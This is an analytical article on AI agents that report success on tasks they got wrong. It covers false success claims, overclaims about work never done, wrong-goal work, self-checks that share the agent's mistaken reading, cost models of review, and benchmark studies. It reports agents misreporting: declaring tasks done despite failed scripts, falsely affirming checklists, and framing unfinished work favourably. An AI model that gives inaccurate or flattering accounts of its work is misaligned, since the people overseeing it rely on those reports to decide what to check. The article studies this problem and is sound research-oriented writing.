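# When AI agents report success on the wrong task: evidence on completion reports, user review and undetected errors

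## What a completion report claims, and the ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it carry out requests as well as discuss them. Given a question about a spreadsheet, an agent opens the file, runs the calculation, edits the cells and saves the result, whereas a plain chatbot only writes a reply. Software around the model, which engineers call a harness, passes the request to the model, runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. This repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of another tool call. That message is the completion report, an account of what the agent did and whether the task is finished.

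An agent's run produces more than a completion report. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the run's trajectory from its outcome. The trajectory (or transcript) is the complete record of the run, including every tool call, intermediate result and the model's reasoning. The outcome is the state of things once the agent stops. A flight-booking agent may end by reporting "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

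Users could often read the trajectory, the log of the agent's work, but mostly they don't, because reading it would take up the time they hoped to save by delegating. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how software developers hand off a task, come back to a report, and use it to decide what to review and what to accept. When a job spans several sessions, a fresh agent relies on the notes an earlier one left, so a mistake in a report can become the next agent's starting assumption. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds this reliance on reports into its formal model, in which the user cannot see the trajectory and judges whether the task succeeded from the final report alone. That is slightly too strong, since the user usually receives the spreadsheet or the code as well, though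 this only helps if the error is visible there.

### Three questions about finished work

In an invented example, a manager asks an agent how many customers the firm lost last quarter. The agent finds a table of accounts with cancellation dates and counts the ones that fall in the quarter. Its full report is "The query ran. The totals reconcile. The answer is 420. Done." But the manager meant customers who stopped paying. Many of them never cancel, and their accounts stay open after a card expires or an invoice goes unanswered, so the count leaves them out.

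| Sentence in the report | What would settle it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The query ran." | The database log | True |
| "The totals reconcile." | Adding up the monthly cancellations | True |
| "The answer is 420." | A recount of cancelled accounts | True, as a count of cancellations |
| "Done." | What the manager meant by "lost" | False |

A strict reader could fairly call "The answer is 420" false as well, since the manager will take it for a count of customers who stopped paying. The number is correct only as an answer to the agent's own question, which the report doesn't state. Still, a colleague who reran the query and added up the months again would also get 420.

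Asking whether a completion report is true combines three separate questions: whether the agent pursued the right goal, whether it did the work it set out to do, and whether the report describes that work truthfully. In the case of the lost customers, the agent pursued the wrong goal, did the work it set out to do, and described that work truthfully except for one word. Statisticians sometimes call the right answer to the wrong question an error of the third kind, and the agent's count is a reasonable example.

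This is wrong-goal work, a term used here for work that carries out a reading of the request other than the one the user meant or wrote. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a developer explicitly asks for (instructions) from what the developer actually wants (intentions). Its category for misread intent consists largely of plausible guesses. For example, a developer who wants numbered pages asks for pagination, and the agent builds a page that scrolls forever. The manager's "lost" was similarly open to more than one reading.

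Ambiguous requests are only one source of misreading, though. Park (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, describes agents going wrong on rules that the task set out in writing. In one clinical-data task the agent applied the right rule for flagging treatment-emergent events, but to a different population from the one the protocol specified, and wrote "Y" where the correct flag was "N". (Park works at Turing, a company that sells evaluation data and so has a commercial interest in failures that ordinary checks miss. The individual cases are concrete enough to be useful anyway.)

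The agent in the clinical task checked its output against its own reading of the rules, and the check passed. A self-check is any test or inspection an agent runs on its own work before reporting. Park argues that the solution and the self-check both come from one interpretation. If that interpretation is wrong, the two will be consistent with each other but both wrong for the task. The manager's totals reconcile for this reason, since both sides of the sum include cancellations.

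If the database had timed out, the manager would have seen a visible failure, one revealed by a crash, a failed test, a refusal or an admission. Instead, the manager received a plausible artifact, an output that looks finished and shows no outward sign of being wrong. It contains a silent defect, an error that passes the checks the user can see. Park gives a real report much like the invented one. An agent building a forecast ended its report with "2,400 rows, no nulls, sensible levels", all of which was true. But the task required the forecast error to stay under a stated threshold, and the agent never computed that error.

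Review burden is the time and attention people spend checking, questioning and repairing an agent's work. Detection delay is the time between delivery and when somebody notices the fault. In the manager's case, it might last a day or until the next board meeting. Calibration is how well an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the agent had written that it was 90% sure of the 420, good calibration would mean that about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

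A report can also be wrong when the agent has the right goal. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that created four new to-do files, as it was supposed to, and saved them to the project. It then reported that the list of pending items had grown from 6 to 14, when the true total was 10.

Another of their cases involves a pull request, which is a set of changes proposed for a software project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch to the server and reported "Done." The tests and the push were real, but the agent had pushed to the main repository while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the pull request was not updated. Yang and colleagues conclude that task success and faithful reporting are distinct properties, so evidence of success does not show that the report is faithful, and the to-do files support this conclusion.

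### False success, overclaims and deception

In conversation people describe most of this as agents lying. Researchers use narrower terms, and the terms overlap less than one might expect.

False success is a claim that a task is complete when it is not. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to their card when the database has no record of it. False success differs from honest failure, where the agent admits it could not do the job or hands the customer to a person, and from crashes and refusals, which nobody mistakes for success. It does not require confident prose. In one of the two test suites Advani examined, agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, and a false "success" there also counts.

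The definition of false success compares an agent's claim with the result, whatever the cause. A tool might have broken, or the agent might have stopped early or done wrong-goal work and then said "done". The lost-customers report is therefore a false success too, though it is harder to measure. A program can look up whether a refund exists, but it can mark 420 as wrong only if someone has already written down what "lost" means. If the manager had done that, the agent might well have counted the right thing.

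An overclaim is a report of work or checks that the agent's own records show it did not do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent claiming to have read a file it never opened. The paper's criterion requires no guess about intent and applies whether or not the delivered work is correct.

By that test, the agent that reported 420 did not overclaim, because it ran the query it said it ran. If its report had added "I also checked this against the billing system" and the trajectory contained no such step, that would be an overclaim, even if 420 was the number the manager wanted.

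When an agent has covered only part of the material, Smyth and colleagues call its report an admission if it discloses the gap, an omission if it doesn't mention the gap, and an explicit overclaim if it claims full coverage. They count omissions and explicit overclaims together as misleading. If an agent searched two of the firm's three regional databases and reported only a total, that would be an omission.

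They also distinguish overclaiming from hallucination, because researchers judge a hallucination against the input or general knowledge, and an overclaim against tool records the agent already has. This distinction seems useful because an agent that never opened a file has access to that fact, even if it lacks other information about the world.

Yang and colleagues use a broader category, "unfaithful reporting", which covers false or unsupported claims about the agent's own actions and results. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy", based on a health check that described the previous version. The check had happened and the service was healthy, but the agent credited the result to the wrong version of the software. Including unsupported claims in the definition matters here because a search for invented actions would probably miss this mistake.

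Deception is the hardest term to pin down. In ordinary use it implies that the speaker knows better, or at least means to leave a false impression. Guo and colleagues use the word with a thinner definition. Write g for the user's goal, τ for the trajectory, R for the final report, and Φ for a function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. "Agentic upward deception" occurs when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

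or, in words, when the task looks successful from the report and unsuccessful from the record. They say explicitly that they do not mean a maliciously learned policy.

The inequality Guo and colleagues use is broader than the behaviour they test. Taken alone, it would classify the agent that counted cancellations as dishonest, because measured against what the manager wanted, its report looks like a success (1) and its trajectory is a failure (0). But Guo and colleagues start from an agent that is trying to achieve g, which excludes misreadings. Their experiments mostly break a tool or withhold a file, so the agent runs into the obstacle before it writes its report. They also score an agent as honest if it invents a stand-in for the missing file and makes that clear.

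Nothing in the lost-customers story suggests deliberate deception, since the agent never considered the other reading. If the trajectory showed it noticing thousands of unpaid open accounts and then saying no more about them, the case would look worse. Even then, it would be hard to say whether the agent had concealed something or just been careless.

Studies in this area count different events, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Advani counts completion claims that the end state contradicts. Smyth and colleagues compare reports with tool records, and Yang and colleagues judge individual claims against the evidence behind them. Park comes closest to measuring wrong-goal work, because Turing's team labelled what went wrong separately from what the agent claimed about it. Tang and colleagues have a category for misread intent, but they record a case only when the developer objects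 in the conversation, so their data would not include a manager who accepts the 420 and moves on.

### Where the idea of "apparent success" comes from

People worried about flattering reports before AI agents existed. Guo and colleagues take the term "upward deception" from management research on subordinates who hide bad news from their superiors, which dates back to at least 1973. In AI safety, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra each wrote influential scenarios in which training rewards systems for results that look good to human judges, and the gap between apparent and actual quality eventually leads to catastrophe.

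In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt gave the everyday version its current name, "apparent-success-seeking", in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The term refers to a fairly general tendency to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He describes agents that oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He suspects the cause is training on tasks that are hard to grade, where an output that looks complete earns about the same reward as one that is complete. Smyth and colleagues cite the post as one motivation for their measurements.

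Two of his anecdotes illustrate this. In the first, he asked an agent to set up some new machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent told him the task was done. In the second, he asked an agent to switch a codebase to asynchronous operation, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but never made the program use them. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

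Greenblatt does not think the behaviour reflects coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage, and he says he has not seen Anthropic's models lie directly, clearly and in an obviously intentional way. But the same post describes agents writing a required sentence saying they had completed a checklist when they hadn't, and he calls that statement "clearly a lie", so the distinction is a fine one. The evidence is mostly one researcher's experience with two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on unusually hard tasks with little supervision. He says his way of working probably makes these problems more common and more visible. The post is therefore weak as a measurement, though it has held up well as a description of what to measure.

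This problem also differs from the miscounted customers in how a user can discover it. Greenblatt found that if he asked an agent outright whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically told him at once that it had not. If the manager asked the same question of the agent that counted cancellations, it would sincerely answer yes. To find the mistake, the manager would have to ask what the agent had counted.

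## Why a plausible wrong result can cost more than a visible failure

A database timeout would have delayed the manager who asked about lost customers by perhaps a quarter of an hour. The wrong count of 420 causes no delay on the day it arrives, but it goes into a slide and then into a budget. When somebody finally notices the unpaid accounts, people have to redo the budget as well as the query.

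Sometimes the same fault could lead to either a visible failure or a plausible wrong result. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal-assistant agent in which a logging bug saved an error page into a cache. The language model that read the cache turned the page into an industry analysis of a platform crisis that never happened, and the user received it as a routine digest. Wu calls this "fail-plausible". If the user had seen the error page itself, it would have been a minor nuisance.

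### A small cost model

Five quantities are enough to compare the two kinds of failure. The values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of tasks the agent gets wrong | 0.10 |
| d | Chance that a review catches an error | 0.4 |
| c | Cost of one review | 10 minutes |
| r | Cost of repairing an error at once | 15 minutes |
| L | Cost of an error that somebody finds later | 240 minutes |

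Suppose the agent does 100 tasks and gets ten wrong. If all ten failures are visible, the user repairs each one straight away, which takes 10 × 15 = 150 minutes. If all ten look plausible and nobody reviews the work, the total loss is 10 × L = 10 × 240 = 2,400 minutes.

If the user reviews everything, each task costs c. A share d of the errors then costs r, and the rest still cost L. The cost per task is

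c + p × [d × r + (1 − d) × L]

and for 100 tasks that is 1,000 + 10 × (6 + 144) = 2,500 minutes. Subtracting this expression from p × L, the cost per task without review, gives what review saves. It is positive only when

p × d × (L − r) > c.

In the example the left side is 9 minutes and a review takes 10, so review does not pay. It starts to pay once d passes 10 / 22.5, or about 0.44. (Experiments on people, which come later, bear on whether real reviewers get there.)

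The errors matter even though reviewing the work doesn't save time overall. Reviewing and not reviewing both take about sixteen times as long as repairing the visible failures. Even a perfect reviewer would bring the total down only to 1,150 minutes, because 90 of the 100 reviews are spent on work that was fine. An agent that failed visibly on every task would require 1,500 minutes of repairs, which is still less than the time lost to ten silent defects nobody looks for. That agent would be useless, and 15 minutes is too low an estimate for each repair if the user has to do everything by hand, but the comparison shows how much of the lost time comes from not knowing which ten tasks went wrong.

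The 2,400 minutes are also easy to overlook because other people tend to spend them, weeks later. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes tracking a "Verification Tax", the cost of checking and rework divided by the cost of generating the work, and warns that a low figure can come from skipped tests or rubber-stamped reviews.

### Where the rule comes from, and what it leaves out

Factories had a version of this rule long before AI. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes the statistician W. Edwards Deming's "all-or-none rule", which says a firm should inspect every incoming part if the defective share exceeds k1/k2, and otherwise none. Here k1 is the cost of inspecting a part and k2 is the extra cost of fixing the finished product, so this is the rule above with d = 1. In Deming's example, a television maker tested every circuit at $0.30 each. Repairing a bad circuit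 in a finished set cost $30, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of circuits were bad, so testing cost the company nearly $0.30 more per circuit than it saved.

Deming's rule assumes a stable process. Papadakis, who tested the rule on manufacturing cases in a 1985 article, calls it critical that control charts monitor the process continuously and that no batch made while the process was out of control reaches the inspector. These conditions seem hard to meet with AI agents, whose error rate can change with a new model version or a different kind of request.

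The small model also assumes that p is known and equal for all tasks, that there are no false alarms, that repairs always work, and that every missed error causes the same loss. The next table changes one value at a time.

| Change | No review | Review at d = 0.4 | Review pays once d passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 2,500 | 0.44 |
| Late errors cost 480 minutes | 4,800 | 3,940 | 0.22 |
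| A review takes 5 minutes | 2,400 | 2,000 | 0.22 |
| Half of missed errors never matter | 1,200 | 1,780 | 0.95 |
| The agent gets 2% of tasks wrong | 480 | 1,300 | Never |

The fourth row draws on a model of software testing from *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006). The model multiplies the cost of a missed fault by the probability that the fault ever causes a failure in use. Many errors are in files that nobody opens again, and fixing them gains the reviewer nothing.

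In the last row, a better agent makes so few errors that checking for them is no longer worth the money, but each remaining error costs as much as before. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a related pressure in which the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of having a person verify it, which pushes firms towards deploying agents without verification.

Skipping review also requires knowing that p is low. With these numbers, even perfect review is not worth doing when p is below 4.4%. To establish with 95% confidence that p is that low, someone would have to audit about 66 tasks of the same kind and find no errors.

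The ten-minute estimate for review may also be optimistic. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, found that experts needed 109 minutes on average to assess a deliverable that takes a professional 404 minutes to produce. If review time (c) is 109 minutes and the other values stay the same, review would save time only if a late error wasted more than 45 hours.

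Several recent papers on AI output arrive at nearly the same inequality. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses a confidence threshold, under which a field should be reviewed if its chance of being correct is below 1 − r_H − c/L, where r_H is the chance that an error remains after review. With the example's numbers, the threshold is 0.898. The agent's chance of being correct is 0.9, just above the threshold, so review is again not justified.

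Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derive a "verification surplus" of the same form and then ask who bears the loss. Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of errors, but only 60 of the 240 minutes of late damage fall on them, and colleagues absorb the rest. A ten-minute review then saves the firm 13.5 minutes but saves the reviewer only 2.7, less than the review takes, so a reviewer can rationally skip it without being overconfident or lazy. Huang and colleagues also find that a more capable AI can lower the quality of work from people who are poor at verification, because it tempts them to delegate without checking.

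The catch rate can also depend on volume. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) models reviewers who can handle a limited number of cases a day, so they catch a smaller share of errors as output grows beyond that limit. If the user in the example has time for only 50 reviews, d across all 100 tasks is 0.2.

The published model closest to the one here is probably in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), which treats review as a search with diminishing returns in which the reader chooses how long to look. Checking is worthwhile only when the error rate exceeds κ / (L − r), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one.

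This slightly changes the result of the worked example. If a ten-minute review catches 40% of errors, κ is about 19.6 minutes and the threshold is 8.7%, just under the agent's 10%. The best policy is then a review of a little under three minutes, which catches 13% of the errors and brings the total to about 2,380 minutes. That saves only 20 minutes in 2,400, but it shows that a shorter review can be better than either a ten-minute review or none.

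Lijo also concludes from the same equations that when the agent's error rate is above the threshold, a reader who checks optimally lets errors through at the threshold rate. In that range, a better agent saves the reader time but does not make the finished work more accurate.

### What "done" tells the reader

All of this would be cheaper if the user knew where to look, and telling them is supposed to be the job of the completion report. Bayes' rule gives the condition for a report to help. Write S for success and F for failure. Then

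P(S | "done") / P(F | "done") = [P(S) / P(F)] × [P("done" | S) / P("done" | F)].

The left side is the odds of success after the user reads "done". The first bracket is the odds beforehand, and the second is how often the agent says "done" after success divided by how often it says so after failure. The report raises the odds only if the agent says "done" more often after success. If it says "done" equally often in both cases, the second bracket is 1 and the odds don't change.

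In a hypothetical example, two agents each do 100 tasks and get ten wrong. Agent A always reports "done". Agent B reports "done" after 81 of its 90 successes and two of its ten failures, and "not sure" after the rest.

| Report | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: "done" | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Agent B: "done" | 81 | 2 | 2.4% |
| Agent B: "not sure" | 9 | 8 | 47% |

After reading all of Agent A's reports, a user still knows only that about one task in ten is wrong. Agent B's work is no better, but its user can review the 17 doubtful tasks and accept the others. With d still at 0.4, the review takes 170 minutes, the eight errors among the doubtful tasks add 1,200, and the two among the accepted tasks add 480. The total is 1,850 minutes, 550 less than with no review, and the saving comes entirely from the wording of the reports. If the reports also described what the agent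 was unsure about, and the reviewer therefore caught all eight errors, the total would be 770 minutes.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that someone with time for a fixed number of reviews should use them on the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each further review is worth less than the one before. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI in regulated firms, measured how much of a tool's output reviewers had to check. When the tool gave no signal of confidence, they had no safe basis for checking less than 100%. Once it had to cite sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and the error limit held on new data in 17 of 20 configurations.

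Real agents seem to fall somewhere between A and B, and they catch fewer plausible wrong values than explicit errors. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested agents with tools that were made to fail on purpose. The agents treated 91.3% of explicit tool errors as a problem but only 58.8% of plausible wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool call had worked. If one call in ten is faulty and the agent reports no problem with a call, the chance that this call is faulty falls from 10% to 1.3% when the faults are explicit errors, but only to 5.9% when they are plausible wrong values.

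Work toward the wrong goal is harder still, because an agent that has misread the request has no reason to write "not sure" and so behaves much like Agent A.

*Confident and Wrong* (2026) suggests that running the agent again and comparing the answers often isn't an easy way to avoid this problem. Coding agents that had misread a task produced nearly the same wrong fix on each run, so agreement between runs is common after failure too, and the second bracket stays close to 1.

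An uninformative "done" should at least do no harm, since the reader can ignore it. But a reader who believes it will check too little. In Lijo's model, with κ at 5 minutes and a late error costing 600, someone who thinks the agent is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save about 12 minutes a task and in fact loses 33.5 once the extra errors come due. (This assumes an error rate high enough that even the over-trusting reader checks a little.)

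Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked briefs of nine company figures against official filings. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600, so checking every figure broke even at an error rate of 4.5%. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer mostly checked nothing at 2% and everything at 10% or more. In a further test, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When the prompt gave that rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When it gave 3% instead, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the prompt's time values, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes for missed errors. The test isolates the effect of a false reassurance, but one model following time values written into its prompt is weak evidence of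 how people behave.

### When the visible failure is worse

So far, the only loss counted from a visible failure has been r, the 15 minutes needed for a quick repair. In practice the full loss, v, may be much larger. An unreviewed plausible error is worse than a visible failure only when L exceeds v, and in some ordinary work L is smaller.

A wrong result may be mostly usable. A flawed draft may need one paragraph changed, whereas an agent that stops with only an error message leaves the user to do the whole job. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the severity of GPT-5's failures, defined as deliverables that lost to a human professional's version. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". If GPT-5 had declined the tasks it failed, a professional would have faced nearly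 seven hours of work on each, so for most of them the mediocre draft was surely better than a refusal.

The 3% of failures that are catastrophic could still make the average failure worse than a refusal. Even if all other failures did no harm, this would happen if the catastrophic ones averaged harm equivalent to more than about 225 hours of work. Harm on that scale is easy to imagine from a wrong diagnosis or fraudulent advice, but rather hard to imagine from a slide deck. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time saved leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

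Deadlines raise v as well. If an agent crashes ten minutes before a bid is due, the firm loses the bid, whereas a proposal with a wrong figure in an appendix might still have won. Suppose a missed deadline counts as a loss of 600 minutes. Visible failures would then lose more time than silent errors (2,490 minutes against 2,400) only once four of the ten caused a missed deadline. That seems unlikely for routine work but is quite possible for an agent used mainly at the last minute. Even then, the firm knows after a crash that it has no bid and can phone to ask for an extension.

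Other errors are easy to undo. If L is 25 minutes instead of 240, ten unreviewed errors take up 250 minutes, only 100 more than visible failures, while reviewing everything would take at least 1,150. It then makes sense to use the work and fix problems as they surface. Good engineering can reduce L. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, withdraws an earlier argument that treated the loss from irreversible actions as infinite, and notes that even the loss from a deletion depends on backups, audit logs and rollback.

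In one well-known experiment, consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. They finished 18% to 30% faster than colleagues without it, but were wrong more often, by 14 to 25 percentage points. Lijo calculates that the trade was worth making only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer using less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time, and doubts many clients would accept that. Rollback also helps only after somebody has noticed the error. Changing 420 to the right number takes seconds, but reversing a hiring freeze based on it may take months.

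Finally, review can be worth doing for reasons other than catching errors. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) lists the usual goals of code review as finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping a team aware of its own code. If each review brings a side benefit worth b minutes, the condition becomes p × d × (L − r) + b > c. In the worked example, b needs to be only slightly more than one minute. A junior analyst who learns the customer database by checking the agent's queries could easily gain that much.

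Monperrus draws the opposite conclusion. His position paper argues that agents can now serve all four goals more cheaply than people, that human review of agent-written code tends to become a rubber stamp, and that it is no longer worthwhile for routine changes. In the model's terms, he thinks d is low and c is high. He may be right, but dropping human review without a replacement returns the user to 2,400 minutes, so much depends on the replacement he proposes, review by other agents. If that takes the equivalent of one minute a task, it is worthwhile once it catches 4.4% of errors. An agent that misreads the task in the same way might not catch even that many. *Confident and Wrong* offers mixed evidence on whether using a different model would help. In its tests of four models, seven tasks produced silent failures in at least three of them, while 16 tasks did so in only one.

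## Controlled tests of agents: wrong readings, passing checks and claimed success

In the cost model, a user loses the most time when an agent's errors look like finished work and the agent says "done" whether or not it has succeeded. Researchers can measure how often this happens if they know the right result in advance. In a controlled test, an agent gets a written task and a computer to work on. When the agent stops, a program called a grader, which the agent never sees, inspects the result. Researchers can then compare the grader's verdict with the agent's own checks and closing message.

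### Competent work on the wrong problem

Park's August 2026 analysis comes closest to the case of the lost customers. It covers Terminal-Bench 3.0, a collection of hard tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Park's team at Turing took the 45 hardest tasks in its own set and ran ten combinations of model and harness eight times on each, for 3,600 runs. It excluded failures that were caused by a faulty harness or grader, or that left too little evidence to classify. For each of the remaining 2,980 failures, it recorded what had gone wrong and what the agent said had happened.

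| What went wrong | Tasks | Share of failures | Success declared after a passing self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the problem | 18 | 38.4% | 65% |
| Left out a stated requirement | 13 | 28.8% | 60% |
| Missed a stated numerical threshold | 10 | 22.1% | 77% |
| Broke when operations overlapped or repeated | 4 | 9.0% | 67% |
| Delivered nothing usable | 17 | 1.8% | 0% |

Agents that misread the problem usually solved a coherent problem different from the one in the instructions. In 528 of these failures, they calculated correctly but used the wrong set of records, as with the clinical flags. In another 395, they confused two sets of identifiers and attached records to the wrong owner, and in 220, they turned a rule written in prose into the wrong formula.

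Leaving out a requirement can look much the same from the outside. One task involved a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. When somebody deletes an item, the database leaves a marker so that a copy that missed the deletion can't restore it. The agent never consulted the markers, and a deleted item reappeared. In its final message, the agent reported that all 14 end-to-end tests passed, with identical output across five runs, but no run included a copy that had missed a deletion.

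The 38.4% figure mostly reflects the choice of tasks and is not a measure of how often agents misread requests. Turing's reviewers had identified the trap in each task, and the team labelled failures against that trap. The trap was a misreading in 18 of the 45 tasks (40%), and those tasks produced 38.4% of the failures. The next three rows match as closely, with 29%, 22% and 9% of the tasks producing 28.8%, 22.1% and 9.0% of the failures. Turing also has a commercial interest in such findings, which is another reason for caution.

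How often the agents claimed success seems to depend less on the mix of failures, since the last column stays between 60% and 77% for every kind of failure that left a usable result. Overall, in 65.4% of failures, the agent ran its own check, read it as a pass and declared success.

If claims without such a check count too, agents asserted success in 84.3% of failing runs and 80.6% of passing runs. By Bayes' rule, a reader who gave a run a 50% chance of passing should lower that to about 49% after reading that it succeeded. Agents hedged or flagged a gap more often in passing runs (7.1%) than in failing ones (3.7%), so a reader who took these rates literally would become more confident that a run had passed on seeing a hedge.

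That last result probably shouldn't be taken at face value. The ten configurations differed almost fivefold in capability, so the stronger ones produced most of the passes. If stronger models also hedge more, hedging will be associated with passing in the pooled data, even if every model hedges more when it is wrong.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) reduce this problem by sampling equally from each model. The two Amazon researchers gave coding agents chains of 20 requests from the histories of real software projects, with each request building on the agent's earlier work. For each of five models, they sampled 60 submissions that the hidden tests had rejected and 60 that the tests had accepted. The agents claimed success in 79.3% of the rejected submissions and 69.7% of the accepted ones. Most of the gap comes from one model, Claude Fable 5, and without it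 the difference could easily be chance. Still, in two quite different data sets, an agent's claim of success on hard technical work was no reason to expect that it had succeeded.

### Why the agent's own check agrees with it

Another of Park's cases shows how a sound check can confirm a wrong result. The task involved a program that divides a job into chunks and assigns them to tasks running at the same time. Its output was supposed to be the same however it assigned the chunks. The failure went roughly like this:

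1. The agent treated the requirement as "the program gives the same output every time it runs".
2. It wrote a program that did this.
3. It designed a check to match, which was to run the program 100 times and compare the outputs.
4. Every run assigned the chunks in the same way, so all 100 outputs were identical.
5. The agent reported, truthfully, that "all 100 runs are byte-identical".
6. The grader changed the assignment, and the output changed with it.

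A check like this tests whether the program does what the agent meant it to do. It can therefore catch a slip in carrying out the task but not a misreading of the task, however often the agent repeats the check.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *VerifierBench*, where agents wrote only the check. Each agent received a task's instructions and environment and had to write a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects the rest. Across 19 models, these programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. Agents tended to add conditions that were not in the task.

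The researchers then read 16 faulty checks closely. One, for a bug in the web framework Django, wrongly rejected any repair that edited a certain kind of file. The agent had tried the check on a valid repair, which passed, but that repair edited a different file. In eight of the 16 cases, the agent had tested its check only on solutions that its mistaken assumption allowed. Yin and colleagues call this "confirmatory self-testing". They picked the cases to explain failures they had already seen, so the eight cases can't be used to estimate how common it is. These checks were too strict, whereas those in Park's cases were too lenient. But an agent that used such a check on its own work would still see a pass, because the work and the check share the same assumption.

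One of Cuadron and Gupta's examples is closer to the case of the lost customers, because the request didn't mention the behaviour the agent broke. In a project for building command-line programs, an earlier request had added three labels that programmers attach to a function, and each label worked alone. The next request asked for the labels to work together. The agent started a fresh conversation, saw that the labels were only one change old, and concluded there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. It removed their ability to work alone, tested them in combination, and reported that all 41 application tests passed. Two hidden tests from the previous request then failed. Half of all graded attempts at this request succeeded, so the misreading was avoidable.

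### How much a passing check is worth

Self-checks are still useful, and Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, an earlier version of the benchmark. In each run, they found when the agent first had a complete solution, recreated the computer's state at that point, and graded the solution. They could then compare the result of the agent's next check with the grade.

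Agents checked their work in 99.5% of these cases. Their checks exposed 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and when a check did show an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. A pass was much weaker evidence, since only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were correct. (All of these are averages over the ten models.)

| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions exposed | Correct, given a pass | Correct at the end |
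|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 78% |
| Average of ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 57% |

Passing a check raised the average chance that a solution was correct from 32% to 52%. Agents also used the errors they found to improve their solutions, raising accuracy by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the end of the run.

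Solutions that passed the checks were more likely to be correct when they came from the two stronger models than from the small Qwen model, because the stronger models started with more correct solutions. But their checks exposed a smaller share of their mistakes than Qwen's did, probably because a capable model makes fewer of the mistakes that a quick test would catch.

The AI judges' labelling behind the 61.4% figure was generous in one respect, because it counted an error as exposed if it was visible in the output, even if the agent at first failed to notice it. But the judges also counted very narrow checks as passes, such as confirming that a file existed, and stricter tests would presumably make a pass more informative. Their labels fully matched human labels on 77% to 87% of a small validation set.

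These results are compatible with Park's, in which agents ran a validation command in 76.4% of passing runs and 76.8% of failing ones, because the two studies graded work at different stages. Luo and colleagues graded the first complete attempt, which still contained ordinary slips. Park graded the final work, after agents had repaired many of the mistakes that their checks could find. She also recorded whether an agent ran a check, which is less informative than whether the check passed. Users receive a completion report at the end, so her figures are closer to their situation.

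Cuadron and Gupta also recorded whether the last test run before submission passed. It passed in 78.0% of the submissions that the hidden tests rejected and 73.0% of those they accepted, a difference that could be due to chance. In at least 14% of the rejected submissions, the agent's own output had included the name of a test that later failed in grading, and the agent submitted anyway. An agent might have dismissed such a failure as an old problem unrelated to its task.

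When the researchers told agents only that verification had failed, the agents repaired between 29% and 45% of their mistakes in one further round. Opening a fresh conversation on the same faulty code without that message made little difference. For the two models that were also given the names of the failing tests, the repair rate rose from about 30% to about 46%. So in a fair number of cases, the agent could fix its mistake and only needed to be told it had made one.

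### Passing tests that somebody else wrote

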